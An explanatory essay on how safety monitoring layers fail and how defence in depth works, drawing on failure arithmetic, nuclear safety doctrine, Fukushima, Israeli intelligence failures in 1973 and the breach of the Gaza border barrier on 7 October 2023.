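# Single points of failure in safety monitoring, and how defence in depth is designed and tested

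## How monitoring layers fail, and what defence in depth adds

A monitoring layer is any sensor, service, program or person whose task is to notice a dangerous condition and report it. Examples include smoke detectors, radar stations, night nurses and software that scans a network for intruders. Most dangerous systems have at least one, and the people who run them assume a warning will come in time when they decide how many guards to post or how full to fill a tank. Sometimes the warning does not come, or nobody acts on it. Engineers therefore use defence in depth, which means setting several protections against the same harm and arranging them so that the failure of one does not defeat the rest.

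A family sleeps upstairs in a house whose only smoke alarm is in the downstairs hall. The parents shut the bedroom doors at night and keep no ladder by the window, because they expect the alarm to wake everyone with some minutes to spare. That expectation is a *planning assumption*, a belief about whether a warning will come, how early, and whether someone will act on it, on which the rest of a safety plan depends. The alarm is a *single point of failure*, a component whose failure alone defeats the protection of the whole system. Even a working alarm helps only if the *warning time*, the interval between the alarm and the harm, is long enough for the response. Three minutes is enough for two adults but may not be for a grandfather with a walking frame. Defence in depth in this house could mean adding a second alarm on the landing, a fire door at the foot of the stairs and a ladder. Only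 the alarm is a monitoring layer. The door, for example, holds back the fire whether or not anyone has noticed it.

### Three ways a layer can be incomplete

Smoke alarms do not respond to carbon monoxide. If a boiler leaks the gas, a working smoke alarm stays silent, and testing it every week would not reveal the problem. This is a *coverage gap*, a route to harm that a monitoring layer does not watch at all. To find one, somebody has to list the routes to harm without starting from the device, then check which device covers each. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which issues safety standards for reactors, describes a method of this kind in *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024). The method starts from the safety functions that keep the barriers against a radioactive release intact, then sets out the challenges to those functions and the mechanisms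 that lead to the challenges.

A smoke alarm with a flat battery looks the same as a working one, so the family learns of the fault on the night of the fire. This is a *hidden fault*, a failure of a monitoring layer that nobody notices until the layer is needed. Such faults are the typical weakness of equipment that sits idle most of its life. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They counted the dangerous failures that automatic checks do not detect, which are usually discovered in a functional test or when the equipment is needed. They found 65 among 5,921 fire detectors and 112 among 1,746 process transmitters, which measure level, pressure, temperature and flow. A proof test, in which someone deliberately operates the idle device, catches such failures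 if it is done before the device is needed.

An alarm can work correctly and still fail to protect people. An *unheeded alarm* is a correct warning that people receive but explain away, fail to pass on or fail to act on. The usual cause is false alarms, which sound when there is no danger. A family whose smoke alarm goes off whenever the toast burns will eventually ignore it during a real fire. Designers face a trade-off, because a more sensitive detector misses fewer dangers but raises more false alarms. Once people have stopped believing an alarm, a better sensor will not solve the problem. James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, lists untrustworthy alarms, along with unworkable procedures and faulty construction, among the long-lasting weaknesses that managers and designers build into their own defences (Reason, 2000, *Human error*).

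### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose two detectors each miss 1 danger in 100, and they miss independently, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely. Both miss together in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of cases, or 1 in 10,000. The main attraction of layers is that two mediocre detectors can match one excellent detector, which would be hard to build and even harder to verify. A few hundred trials give a fair estimate of a miss rate of 1 in 100, but a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes tens of thousands. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (INSAG-10, 1996), a report by the IAEA's safety advisory group, makes the same point about reactors. If a plant has several independent levels of defence, moderate reliability is enough for each component, and operating experience provides real failure rates. With fewer levels, or levels that depend on each other, each component must meet a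 stricter target, and the data to check it are scarce and highly uncertain.

Defence in depth depends on layers that fail independently. Two smoke alarms from the same faulty batch, or on the same dead circuit, fail together. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which several layers fail through one shared cause, such as a supplier, a power source, a sensor or a belief. Layers built by separate teams can also fail together, because the teams can make mistakes on the same hard part of a problem. Engineers usually quantify this dependence with the *beta factor* (β), the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. In the model that Hauge and colleagues use, a component with failure rate λ has an independent failure rate of (1 − β)λ and a common-cause failure rate of βλ.

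The same split works for missed dangers. If each layer misses with probability *p*, both miss with probability

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

At p = 0.01 and β = 10 per cent, the shared part is 0.001 and each layer's private part is 0.009. The joint miss rate is 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108, about eleven times the 0.0001 given by the product rule, and the shared cause accounts for more than nine tenths of it. The table shows how the joint miss rate changes with β, and how much a third layer of the same kind lowers it if the shared cause defeats all three.

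| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two layers both miss | Three layers all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 5 per cent | about 1 in 1,700 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 10 per cent | about 1 in 925 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 15 per cent | about 1 in 640 | about 1 in 670 |
| 20 per cent | about 1 in 480 | about 1 in 500 |

Adding a third layer to two existing ones cuts the probability that every layer fails a hundredfold if the layers share no causes of failure, but by less than a tenth if β, the share of each layer's failures that come from shared causes, is 10 per cent. Halving β for the two layers reduces that probability far more than adding a third, so it is sensible to spend the money on reducing what the layers have in common.

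Real equipment seems to fall in the lower half of that table. The handbook values that Norwegian oil engineers had been using ran from 5 to 7 per cent, and most such figures came from expert judgement and the nuclear industry. From their field data, Hauge and colleagues propose 11 to 20 per cent, with 15 per cent for both fire detectors and process transmitters. The raw proportions are higher still, with 19 of the 65 hidden faults in fire detectors belonging to common-cause events. The counts also varied widely between installations, some of which had no such events for a given type of equipment, so the second digit of the proposed values is unreliable. The figures apply to devices of one kind, in one group, failing from one root cause within a limited time. Two quite different devices should fail together less often, but the Norwegian counts do not show by how much.

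Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, a paper on techniques for keeping AI systems from causing harm, compare one technique that fails with probability 0.01 with ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the ten are independent, all of them fail together once in ten billion times. If they are perfectly correlated, they fail together with probability 0.1, so the single technique is more reliable. Even weak correlation can remove the advantage of using ten techniques. With β at only 10 per cent, the beta-factor formula gives a 0.01 probability that all ten fail together, the same as the failure probability of the single technique.

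These calculations cover only dangers that at least one layer can detect. If a tenth of the routes to harm lie outside the view of both layers, and danger is equally likely to come by any route, then a tenth of all dangers get through unseen. On the other routes, two independent layers together miss 1 danger in 10,000, which adds 0.00009. The total miss rate is therefore 0.10009, compared with 0.1 if both layers caught everything on the routes they watch. Years of work on the existing detectors could catch fewer than one additional danger in 10,000, while a crude new sensor that covered half of the unwatched routes and caught half of the dangers on them would catch one in 40.

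A detector's measured miss rate understates the risk from an opponent who can choose how to attack, because people test the detector against the dangers they built it for. A burglar who knows which window has no sensor will go in through that window.

### Where the doctrine comes from

Defence in depth entered nuclear safety in the 1960s and early 1970s, according to *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* (Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud, 2017). It began as a series of physical barriers between the radioactive material and the outside world. Engineers then saw that the barriers needed protecting and developed three levels: a cautious design, systems to control abnormal operation, and safety equipment for accidents. The core melt at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the Chernobyl accident in 1986 led them to plan for the failure of all three. The five levels used today first appeared in a 1988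 IAEA report (Yllera, 2017, *Assessment of Defence in Depth*), and INSAG-10 set them out in detail in 1996.

Each level comes into play if the one before it fails. Level 1 is prevention, through conservative design and good construction. Level 2 controls abnormal operation and detects failures, and includes most of what an outsider would call monitoring. Level 3 uses engineered safety systems, such as emergency cooling, to handle accidents the designers foresaw. Level 4 manages severe accidents they did not design for, and aims to protect the containment, the structure that keeps radioactive material in. Level 5 is the off-site response, through sheltering, evacuation and control of food.

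The IAEA report makes the independence of the levels a key element of defence in depth, and states that the existence of other defences does not justify running a plant with one missing. To protect against common causes, it prescribes physical separation of duplicate equipment, so that one fire does not reach both sets, and diversity, so that one design or maintenance error does not affect both. Some failures, such as the sudden bursting of a reactor vessel, have no independent defence behind them, and for these the report calls for extra precautions in materials, inspection and safety margins. Because common-cause effects are difficult to quantify, it tells designers to limit them rather than rely on a calculated probability. The same advisory group extended the doctrine to small modular reactors in the IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024).

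Outside the nuclear industry, most people know defence in depth through Reason's comparison of each defence to a slice of Swiss cheese. The holes are the defence's weaknesses, and they keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no harm, but an accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through. Some holes come from what Reason calls active failures, the slips and violations of people in direct contact with the system, like the Chernobyl operators who switched off one safety system after another. Others come from latent conditions, decisions by designers and managers that can lie dormant for years, but which people can find and repair before an accident happens. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces about ten years of revisions to the picture, which John Wreathall directly influenced, and reviews the criticism it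 has since attracted.

The main limit of the Swiss cheese model here is that it hides links between holes. Holes that line up "momentarily" look like bad luck, so a reader of the diagram naturally multiplies small probabilities as if the holes were independent. Reason's own latent conditions can link them. For example, one budget cut can leave both the maintenance crew and the control room short of people. Dung and Mai redraw the diagram in three versions to show this: one with holes in the same places in every slice, one with a single shared hole, and one with scattered holes. The neat row of slices also makes it easy to forget that a barrier may be missing, so a hazard need not pass through every slice. Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues' summary of Reason's theory attributes accidents to either the breakdown or the absence of barriers.

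A single flood disabled several layers of defence at Fukushima Daiichi, a Japanese plant with six reactors on the Pacific coast. The IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) describes the sequence on 11 March 2011. A magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off outside power, and the emergency diesel generators started. The seawalls, designed for a tsunami of at most 5.5 metres, held back the first wave, but about ten minutes later another ran up to 14 or 15 metres and flooded the site. It disabled the seawater pumps, all but one of the diesel generators or their connections and, in Units 1, 2 and 4, the battery supply. Levels 1, 2 and 3 failed together, and level 4 was severely impaired because managing a severe accident takes power and information. The batteries had also powered the instruments, so operators in the control room shared by Units 1 and 2 could no longer read reactor pressure or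 water level. They assumed the worst of Unit 2, until a team reached the equipment about eleven hours after the readings were lost and confirmed that its cooling was running. Unit 1 had no cooling, and its core was melting. Planners had assumed that a plant would never lose all electrical power for more than a short time. Between 2007 and 2009 the operating company, TEPCO, had calculated that an earthquake off that coast could send a wave of around 15 metres into the plant. TEPCO asked for further study but took no interim measures, and the regulator did not insist on any.

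### Layers that warn and layers that act

Some safety systems only warn of a problem, as a smoke alarm does, while others act on it, as a sprinkler does. INSAG-10 places both kinds at level 2 of defence in depth, where some systems announce faults in the control room and others correct a deviation before the reactor reaches its limits. The difference matters when counting layers, because a warning gives protection only if someone hears it, believes it and has time to act. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* concludes that fences, cameras and locks are not independent layers, because they only detect or delay an intruder and all need a response force to be of any use.

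Suppose that two detectors together miss 1 danger in 10,000, but both report to one duty officer who dismisses 1 in 20 correct alarms. About 5 per cent of dangers then get through. The officer is a single point of failure, even though the two detectors make the system look redundant. Adding a third detector that reports to him would only give him more alarms to dismiss.

Automatic safety systems can act without waiting for an operator. When the earthquake struck Fukushima, sensors triggered the shutdown of the three running reactors, and the nuclear chain reaction stopped. INSAG-10 recommends automating the safety systems at least in the first phase of an accident, when people have the least time and are most likely to err. But with automation, a false alarm can trigger a needless action. A needless shutdown loses a day's production, and a needless missile launch is far more serious, so designers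 often require a vote among several sensors before the system acts. Automatic devices can also do the wrong thing while working as designed. Unit 1 at Fukushima had a cooling loop with isolation valves that close if their control power fails. When the operators tried to restart the loop on the evening of the earthquake, it did not work, which suggested that valves inside the containment had closed. The operators could not open those valves from the control room.

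INSAG-10 retains a role for people because a trained person, given time and information, can deal with a situation that nobody planned for, which no automatic system can do. When staff at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 3 lost the normal means of opening the pressure relief valves, they collected batteries from cars and carried them into the control room to power the valves. Pressure fell, and after more than four hours without cooling, fire engines began pumping water into the reactor.

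## Israel in October 1973: a defence plan that needed 48 hours' warning

On 6 October 1973, the Jewish fast day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel simultaneously. Israel had a small standing army holding the east bank of the Suez Canal and the Golan Heights, which it had captured in the Six-Day War of 1967. Reservists, civilians who returned to uniform when called, made up two thirds of Israel's battlefield strength, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Israel Failed to Activate Top Secret System Ahead of Yom Kippur War*. The plan was for the standing army to hold both fronts until the reservists arrived, so it depended on calling them up in time.

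Aman, the army's Directorate of Military Intelligence, was responsible for the warning. Its director, Major-General Eli Zeira, had assured the army that he could warn of any all-out attack early enough for an orderly call-up of the reserves. Histories of the war usually put this warning time at 48 hours. The Agranat Commission (1974), a state inquiry led by Chief Justice Shimon Agranat, found that the army had based its defence plans on this assurance and that Zeira had no grounds for giving it. The planners trusted it so completely that they never worked out in detail how the regular forces alone would stop a surprise attack on both fronts. Aman was also the only body in Israel that evaluated intelligence, so the chief of staff, the defence minister and the prime minister all relied on the same estimate.

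The army was warned about nine and a half hours before the attack. At 3.50 a.m. on the day of the war, a military aide telephoned Prime Minister Golda Meir with a message from Zvi Zamir, head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. According to the Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*, a highly placed source, Ashraf Marwan, had told Zamir in London that both countries would attack that evening. At about 4.30 Zeira notified the army that war would begin at 18.00. It began at about 14.00, and the four-hour error further disrupted the deployment of the regular troops, particularly at the canal.

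The usual figures are about 180 Israeli tanks against 1,400 Syrian ones on the Golan, and about 290 against 1,350 Egyptian ones in Sinai, where some 450 soldiers in the canal forts faced 100,000 Egyptians. The army mobilised its reserves at unprecedented speed and stopped both attacks, which the commission credited partly to the army's commanders' ability to improvise. Israel won after 19 days of fighting and lost more than 2,600 soldiers.

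### The Conception

Aman had plenty of information about the Egyptian and Syrian build-up. Its analysts read that information through a chain of reasoning that Israelis later called "the Conception":

1. Egypt wanted Sinai back and would try to retake it in one large campaign.
2. Such a campaign would fail while Israel controlled the air, so Egypt would first acquire aircraft or missiles that could hit targets deep inside Israel, above all the main airfields.
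3. Egypt did not yet have that capability, so it would not attack.
4. Syria would launch an all-out war only together with Egypt, so Syria would not attack either.

The reasoning rested on reliable reports of Egyptian thinking, and each war scare that passed without a war strengthened it. But in 1972 President Anwar Sadat of Egypt changed his aim to seizing a limited part of Sinai, under the cover of improved air defences, to force negotiations over the rest. He could do that with the weapons he already had, so the first step in the reasoning no longer held. Zamir later claimed to have reported the change, and Zeira denied it. Either way, Aman did not change its estimate.

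This chain of reasoning did not include troop numbers at the front, so analysts could watch the build-up without changing their conclusion. They took the Egyptian deployment for an exercise, since Egypt had held similar ones before, and the Syrian one for a defensive measure. If an analyst puts the chance of war at 1 in 50 and thinks a massing of troops is just as likely before an exercise as before an attack, seeing one leaves the chance at 1 in 50. If he thinks it is ten times as likely before an attack, the chance rises to about 1 in 6. The commission noted that the deployment was unprecedented in its size and in its orientation towards the fronts, so the analysts had reason to treat it as more than routine.

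Some reports were hard to explain as part of an exercise. Egyptian soldiers had permission to break the Ramadan fast, and on the night of 4 October Aman learned that the families of Soviet advisers were leaving Syria. Zeira later testified that the departure troubled him because he had no clear explanation for it. Aman's confidence began to weaken on Friday 5 October, but its summary still described the probability of war as "low", and even "lower than low".

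### Listening devices that were switched off

Israel had a second source of warning, a set of secret eavesdropping devices in Egypt known as the "special means of collection". They picked up telephone and cable traffic, as well as conversations in the rooms where the telephones stood, according to The Wilson Quarterly's (2014) summary of work by the historian Uri Bar-Joseph. Zeira told the Agranat Commission that the devices were his insurance in case the analysts were wrong.

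The devices were switched off most of the time. Egypt had obtained one of them a few months before the war, and Aman feared losing the others. From June 1973 it ran them only intermittently, with a maintenance test of a few hours every few weeks, and only Zeira could order their use, according to Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*. Colonel Menachem Digli testified that he asked Zeira to switch them on two or three times a day from the Sunday to the Thursday before the war. The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures* dates their activation to midnight on Friday, 14 hours before the attack. According to another account, they ran for a few hours several days earlier and picked up nothing unusual.

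Meanwhile the chief of staff, Lieutenant-General David Elazar, and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, believed that the devices were on, and took the absence of any alarm as evidence that no attack was near. Bar-Joseph (2013), in *The "Special Means of Collection"*, uses this misunderstanding to explain why Israel failed to mobilise despite its wealth of information. For Elazar and Dayan the fault was hidden, like the smoke alarm's flat battery, but Zeira knew about it, and Bar-Joseph argues that he deliberately misled them. Raz, in *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*, re-examines whether he did, and also asks how likely the devices were to have produced a warning. Nobody can settle the second question, because the devices did not run throughout the critical week.

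Even with honest reporting, the devices were a flawed safeguard. They existed to test the Conception, but Zeira's confidence in the Conception kept them off, because he did not want to risk exposing them for a war he thought improbable. The belief was therefore a common cause of failure for both the analysts and the equipment that was supposed to catch their mistakes.

It also blocked warnings from people. King Hussein of Jordan warned Meir several weeks before the war. The intelligence departments of the navy and the army's Northern Command concluded that the enemy was preparing to attack, but their assessments did not reach Aman's leaders. Another officer was reprimanded for warning of a Syrian attack, as Keinon reports in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning*. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs*, Zeira's deputy told the commission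 that Zeira had held back a warning report on the eve of the war. Elazar received it at 6.35 the next morning.

Elazar was the person best placed to overrule Aman, but an earlier alarm had weakened his position. In May 1973 the Israeli command had rated an attack more likely than it would in October. Israel carried out a costly mobilisation, and no war followed. Elazar complained afterwards that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, according to the scholar Michael Handel, cited in Richard Betts's *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978). It is hard to tell whether the May alarm was false. Betts quotes another scholar, Avi Shlaim, who points out that a correct warning looks like a mistake if the attacker calls off his plans because the defender has got ready.

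### Was the failure inevitable?

Betts, an American political scientist, argued that no reorganisation can eliminate intelligence failures, because the evidence is ambiguous, judgement is ambivalent, and the safeguards that governments set up after a disaster weaken over time. He thought the worst failures come much less from analysts overlooking data than from the psychology of leaders, who often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. He repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every prediction of war, and boasted that he "was only wrong twice". The researcher's forecasts were useless for defence planning even though they were right in almost every year.

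If some warning failures are unavoidable, a defence plan should not depend on a warning. The forces at the front need to be able to survive a surprise attack until the reserves arrive. The commission's finding about the missing defence plan supports this conclusion.

The opposing view is that this failure was avoidable and that identifiable people caused it. The commission held Zeira and his head of research, Brigadier-General Arye Shalev, primarily responsible for the mistaken estimates. It described Zeira as very able, highly self-confident and ready to act as final arbiter on intelligence. It recommended removing both men, and also Elazar. Bar-Joseph and others have since attributed much of the failure to Zeira's personality, especially his strong need for settled answers. The record supports them on several points. Colleagues disagreed with Zeira at the time, Digli repeatedly asked him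 to use the devices, and a more open director could have used them on the Monday.

Replacing Zeira might not have been enough, however. He had held his post for only a year and had inherited the Conception from his predecessors. American analysts also misread the build-up. In an intelligence bulletin from the day of the attack, reprinted in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* (Marchio, 2023), they judged that war made little sense for Egypt and would be suicidal for Syria's president. This suggests that the reasoning appealed to people who did not work for Zeira, though the evidence is weaker because the Americans may have relied on Israeli assessments.

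After his dismissal, Elazar maintained that he would have mobilised sooner with more of the information, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. The commission thought he already had enough. It believed he should have recommended partial mobilisation at the beginning of the week, to keep Israel's forces in proportion to the enemy's, and extensive mobilisation by Friday morning, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. Such a rule bases mobilisation on what the enemy is able to do, so nobody has to guess Sadat's intentions, but it would also have produced more alarms like the one in May.

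On balance, the two positions are compatible. Different decisions by Zeira or Elazar could well have led Israel to mobilise the reserves a day or two earlier in October 1973. But Betts's argument is about the longer run, in which a plan that works only when the director of intelligence is right, candid and willing to doubt himself will fail under some later director.

### Rival assessments and the devil's advocate

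The remedies were mainly meant to break Aman's monopoly. The Agranat Commission recommended an intelligence adviser to the prime minister, a stronger research unit in the foreign ministry, and an analysis unit in the Mossad. It also recommended limiting Aman's research to military matters. A commission in 1963 had proposed the adviser and the stronger foreign ministry unit, with little result (Roll 2025, *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning*).

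The Israeli army's regional commands began to produce competing analyses, and the Mossad, the foreign ministry and the domestic security service acquired their own analysis departments. The post of intelligence adviser never became established, because the three services opposed it and prime ministers did not want a go-between. Aman kept the largest analysis staff and the leading role in national estimates. Roll blames this on organisational inertia, Aman's resistance and the politicians' lack of interest.

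Zeira's successor at Aman created a review department, usually known as the "devil's advocate", to argue against prevailing assessments. According to *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007), its experienced officers criticise the analysts' papers and write opposing ones, which go straight to Aman's director and all major decision makers. They also write papers on drastic changes for the worse that the defence establishment thinks unlikely. Any analyst may also write a "different opinion" memo disagreeing with their own department, though few do. Kuperwasser ran Aman's research division until 2006 and takes a favourable view of these arrangements.

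There is little evidence of their effect. During the Lebanon war of 2006, a missile fired by the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah struck an Israeli warship whose anti-missile system was off because naval intelligence denied that Hezbollah had such weapons. The devil's advocate unit had correctly argued from existing reports that it did, according to *Devils Advocacy and Cyber Security*, published by Leiden Security and Global Affairs, but this did not protect the ship. The article concludes that devil's advocacy has partly contained groupthink in Israeli intelligence but not removed it.

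In a 2023 history of the unit, which Kobi Michael reviews in INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza describe five decades of varying success. They found that the unit is more effective the more Aman's director trusts its head. This is a problem because the unit exists largely to guard against a director like Zeira, who would be the least likely to trust it. Similar efforts in the Mossad and the domestic security service failed. Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza judge the unit by whether it stimulates competition between interpretations, not by whether its own assessments prove correct, which makes it hard to say what would count as failure.

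American intelligence officials considered creating their own devil's advocate after the 1973 war, but never did. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, asked for an automatic challenge to consensus views, and his staff produced a proposal in November 1974. According to Marchio, senior officials objected that someone assigned to dissent would drift into extreme positions, and that policymakers would not know what to do with a second opinion nobody held. The staff observed that the options most acceptable to managers were generally the least likely to change anything. Betts listed devil's advocacy among the cures that solve old problems but create new ones.

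None of these reforms changed what the army expected of Aman. In 2007 Kuperwasser wrote that Israel's defence strategy still rested largely on the expectation that Aman would provide early warning. After Hamas's attack in October 2023 again caught the country by surprise, Hanan Shai, a reserve colonel, argued that the army must be able to defeat an enemy even when warning fails. Roll accepts that Israel should depend less on strategic intelligence, but thinks it is too early to give it up as a pillar of defence. He points out that limited resources and several hostile neighbours had long forced the country to rely on it.

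## The Gaza border barrier on 7 October 2023

On the morning of 7 October 2023, a Saturday and a Jewish holiday, about 5,500 attackers entered southern Israel from Gaza, a strip of land on the Mediterranean that the Palestinian armed group Hamas had ruled since 2007. Nearly all of them came through holes they had made in the border fence. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Israel had finished upgrading the barrier along the 65-kilometre border less than two years earlier. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas*, it cost 1.1 billion dollars. Officials called it the "Iron Wall", and the army kept few troops behind it.

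### What each layer watched for

The project began after the war of 2014, which had revealed a network of Hamas tunnels under the border. Most of the money went into an underground concrete wall with sensors, meant to block tunnels. The six-metre fence above ground took 122 million shekels of a budget of about 5 billion, or roughly 2.4 per cent, according to The Jerusalem Post's account of an investigation by the Israeli broadcaster N12. A senior officer told N12 that the fence only had to delay attackers by 15 minutes and could not withstand explosives or even a tractor.

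*Failure at the Fence*, a PBS documentary made with The Washington Post, describes the sensors above ground. Seven tethered balloons carried cameras over known trouble spots, but three balloons were out of service that morning, and the manufacturer no longer made that model of camera. Surveillance towers with cameras, infrared sensors and radar could pick out a person almost ten kilometres away. Other towers, a few hundred metres apart, carried heavy machine guns that soldiers fired by remote control.

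Observers, many of them young women doing their military service, watched the pictures in control rooms at army bases near the border. A former observer told PBS that observers had to see a weapon and a threat before they could act, and that they usually fired near people to scare them away from the fence. This procedure suits a handful of intruders. Dany Tirza, who once headed the army's fence administration, said that engineers had built the system to stop people from slipping across, and that stopping an army takes "army tools".

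The observers could give minutes of warning at best, so longer notice had to come from intelligence. Unit 8200, the branch of military intelligence that intercepts communications, listened for Hamas's plans, and Shin Bet, the domestic security service, ran informers in Gaza. Unit 8200 mostly followed senior Hamas leaders and had a policy of not tracking lower-ranking commanders, so it could easily miss preparations that the leaders did not discuss on the telephone.

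Troops were the last layer. Ynetnews' *Minute by minute, IDF orders issued in response to 1st wave*, based on inquiries by the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), puts the force at 671 soldiers and 14 manned tanks, or about ten soldiers per kilometre of border. Middle East Eye, citing security sources, puts the number of soldiers at 767. One of the division's emergency reserve battalions was away training on the Golan Heights.

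The cameras, radar and guns shared many dependencies. The observers needed the cameras to aim the guns, so a drone that destroyed a camera also disabled the gun beside it. Tirza said that the command system for the whole area ran through one control system, which Hamas managed to cut. Helicopters then arrived but could not fire, because their crews relied on someone on the ground to tell them which people were Israeli. The control rooms were inside bases that the attackers could reach within minutes, and many commanders were together on one base. Adding more cameras would have helped little, because they would have had the same dependencies.

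### Three planning assumptions

The plan for the border depended first on Israeli officers' belief that Hamas preferred governing Gaza to fighting Israel. The army admits that it had assumed Hamas "was neither interested nor preparing for a large-scale war", according to the English summary of its findings quoted in NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). An 11-day war in May 2021 strengthened the belief. The army announced that it had dealt Hamas a severe blow and that the underground barrier had cut infiltration to a minimum. Krämer (2025) reports in *IDF admits grave failures ahead of October 7 Hamas attacks* that Hamas drew the opposite lesson, because it had won support in the region without provoking a major ground operation. She adds that, according to the inquiry, no one had discussed the question "what if we're wrong?"

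Officers also assumed that they would detect signs of a large attack beforehand. An informer in Gaza warned Shin Bet to expect an attack in the week after Yom Kippur, at the end of September 2023. His handlers' managers considered him credible but set the report aside, reasoning that more intelligence would arrive if an attack were close. According to The Jerusalem Post, Hamas had already come close to a mass invasion in April 2022, October 2022 and April 2023 without Israeli intelligence noticing. Israel learned this only during the war, from captured documents and prisoners.

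The third assumption was that the barrier would hold until forces arrived, which N12's officer put at 15 minutes. In a captured plan for taking the army base at Nahal Oz, less than a kilometre from the border, Hamas also estimated that a tank would need 15 minutes to get there, and told its fighters to take the base within that time. Hamas had timed Israeli drills to find out how quickly nearby troops could come, according to Ynetnews' *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts*.

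Ynetnews' *Shrinking Gaza buffer zone let terror through* describes how successive ceasefire agreements narrowed the no-entry zone for Palestinians inside Gaza from a kilometre to 100 metres. This left less time to respond to anyone approaching the barrier. A motorcycle at 50 kilometres an hour crosses a kilometre in about 72 seconds and 100 metres in about seven.

These assumptions supported one another. An officer who believed that Hamas was deterred had little reason to worry about how much warning he would get, and one who trusted the warning could accept a small garrison. As with the Conception in 1973, a single belief about the enemy's intentions affected every layer of defence.

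### The night of 6 October

At about 6 p.m. on Friday 6 October, Hamas began briefing a platoon of the Nukhba, its elite force, in a Gaza neighbourhood one or two kilometres from the border, but Israeli field intelligence did not notice. The army detected its first warning signs at about 9 p.m., according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*. These included preparations to fire rockets, fighters entering tunnels, and the activation of Israeli SIM cards in dozens of phones in Gaza, which would give their users more reliable service inside Israel.

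Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* describes how officers explained the signs. Hamas had activated Israeli SIM cards in earlier exercises, so officers thought the activations that night were probably another exercise. Leaks from a cabinet meeting had suggested that Israel might assassinate Hamas leaders, so they thought the other activity was probably defensive. The border had been unusually quiet on Friday after a summer of weekly riots, which commanders took as a good sign. Some had brought their children to spend the holiday on base.

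The chief of staff, Lieutenant-General Herzi Halevi, discussed the signs during the night with the head of Southern Command, Yaron Finkelman, and the head of operations. The head of military intelligence knew of the signs but did not join the discussion, and the commander of the air force heard nothing about them. Halevi was mainly concerned about a tunnel. According to Israel National News, he ordered an immediate check of the barrier for an underground breach, and after the attack started, his first question to the division commander was again about a tunnel. Hamas did not use any tunnels into Israel that day.

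Halevi and Finkelman did not raise the alert. They planned more aerial surveillance for the next day and did not tell the soldiers on the border about the signs, because extra activity there might have shown Hamas that Israel was listening. At 4 a.m. the brigade learned of two breaches in the fence near Nahal Oz, which investigators think were probably unrelated to the invasion. It delayed the morning patrol until it had checked the border for intruders.

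The investigators concluded that the army could have improved its readiness without exposing its sources, and that a single authority with all the information would probably have issued an alert. But a panel of experts led by the retired general Sami Turgeman later reviewed 25 of the army's inquiries and, according to Ynetnews, graded the inquiry into this night "red", meaning poorly conducted and unfit for drawing lessons from. Several accounts give the same basic sequence of signs and calls, but the investigators' judgement that an alert would have been likely deserves some caution.

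### The morning

At 6.29 a.m. Hamas opened fire with rockets and mortars, launching about 1,400 in the first half hour. Soldiers went into shelters under the barrage, partly because by 2023 they treated the alarm "purple rain" as an order to take cover. In Lebanon, the same code words had once been an order to man positions, since shelling could be the start of a ground assault. A video filmed at 6.30 shows infantrymen laughing in a shelter at Nahal Oz, some still in their nightclothes.

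Hamas called the next step its "blinding plan". Drones dropped explosives on towers, cameras and remote-controlled guns. Snipers shot at the observation cameras, and other fighters used rocket-propelled grenades. An observer at the Kissufim base said that the shooting eventually left her team unable to see the border, according to The Times of Israel's *Years of subterfuge, high-tech barrier paralyzed*. At least one gun tower near Kissufim did fire on an approaching group.

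The observers at Nahal Oz could still see the attack as it began. One reported the first attackers at 6.31, before they reached the fence, and another reported an explosion at the fence at 6.33. By 6.42 their officer was describing the positions of both sides to all forces over the radio. Further north, at the Erez crossing, observers reported an approaching convoy at 6.32, according to Ynetnews' *No defense plan, and 120 terrorists took over the base*.

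The observers at Nahal Oz gave warnings, but their base could not act on them. It had 162 soldiers that day, about half its weekday strength, and 81 were combat soldiers. One sentry guarded the gate. The watchtowers were empty, the machine guns were in locked storage, and the tank crews were not on standby. The garrison had never practised defending the base. Attackers broke in roughly half an hour after the first sighting, and naval commandos and police counter-terrorism troops did not begin arriving until 1.30 p.m. Fifty-three soldiers died there, including 16 observers.

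At 6.38 the division raised its highest infiltration alert. It assumed that about 70 attackers were crossing at four to eight places, but 1,175 crossed in the first half hour, and a second wave of about 600 followed after 7.00. Headquarters learned of the scale slowly. At 8.29 it was receiving reports of 55 per cent of the fights then under way, and at 10.00 still only 61 per cent. By about 9.20 Hamas had besieged the division's own command centre. The air force began bombing along the fence at 9.40 to seal it. Finkelman later said that the bombing could have started an hour and a half earlier if he had discussed it with the other commands.

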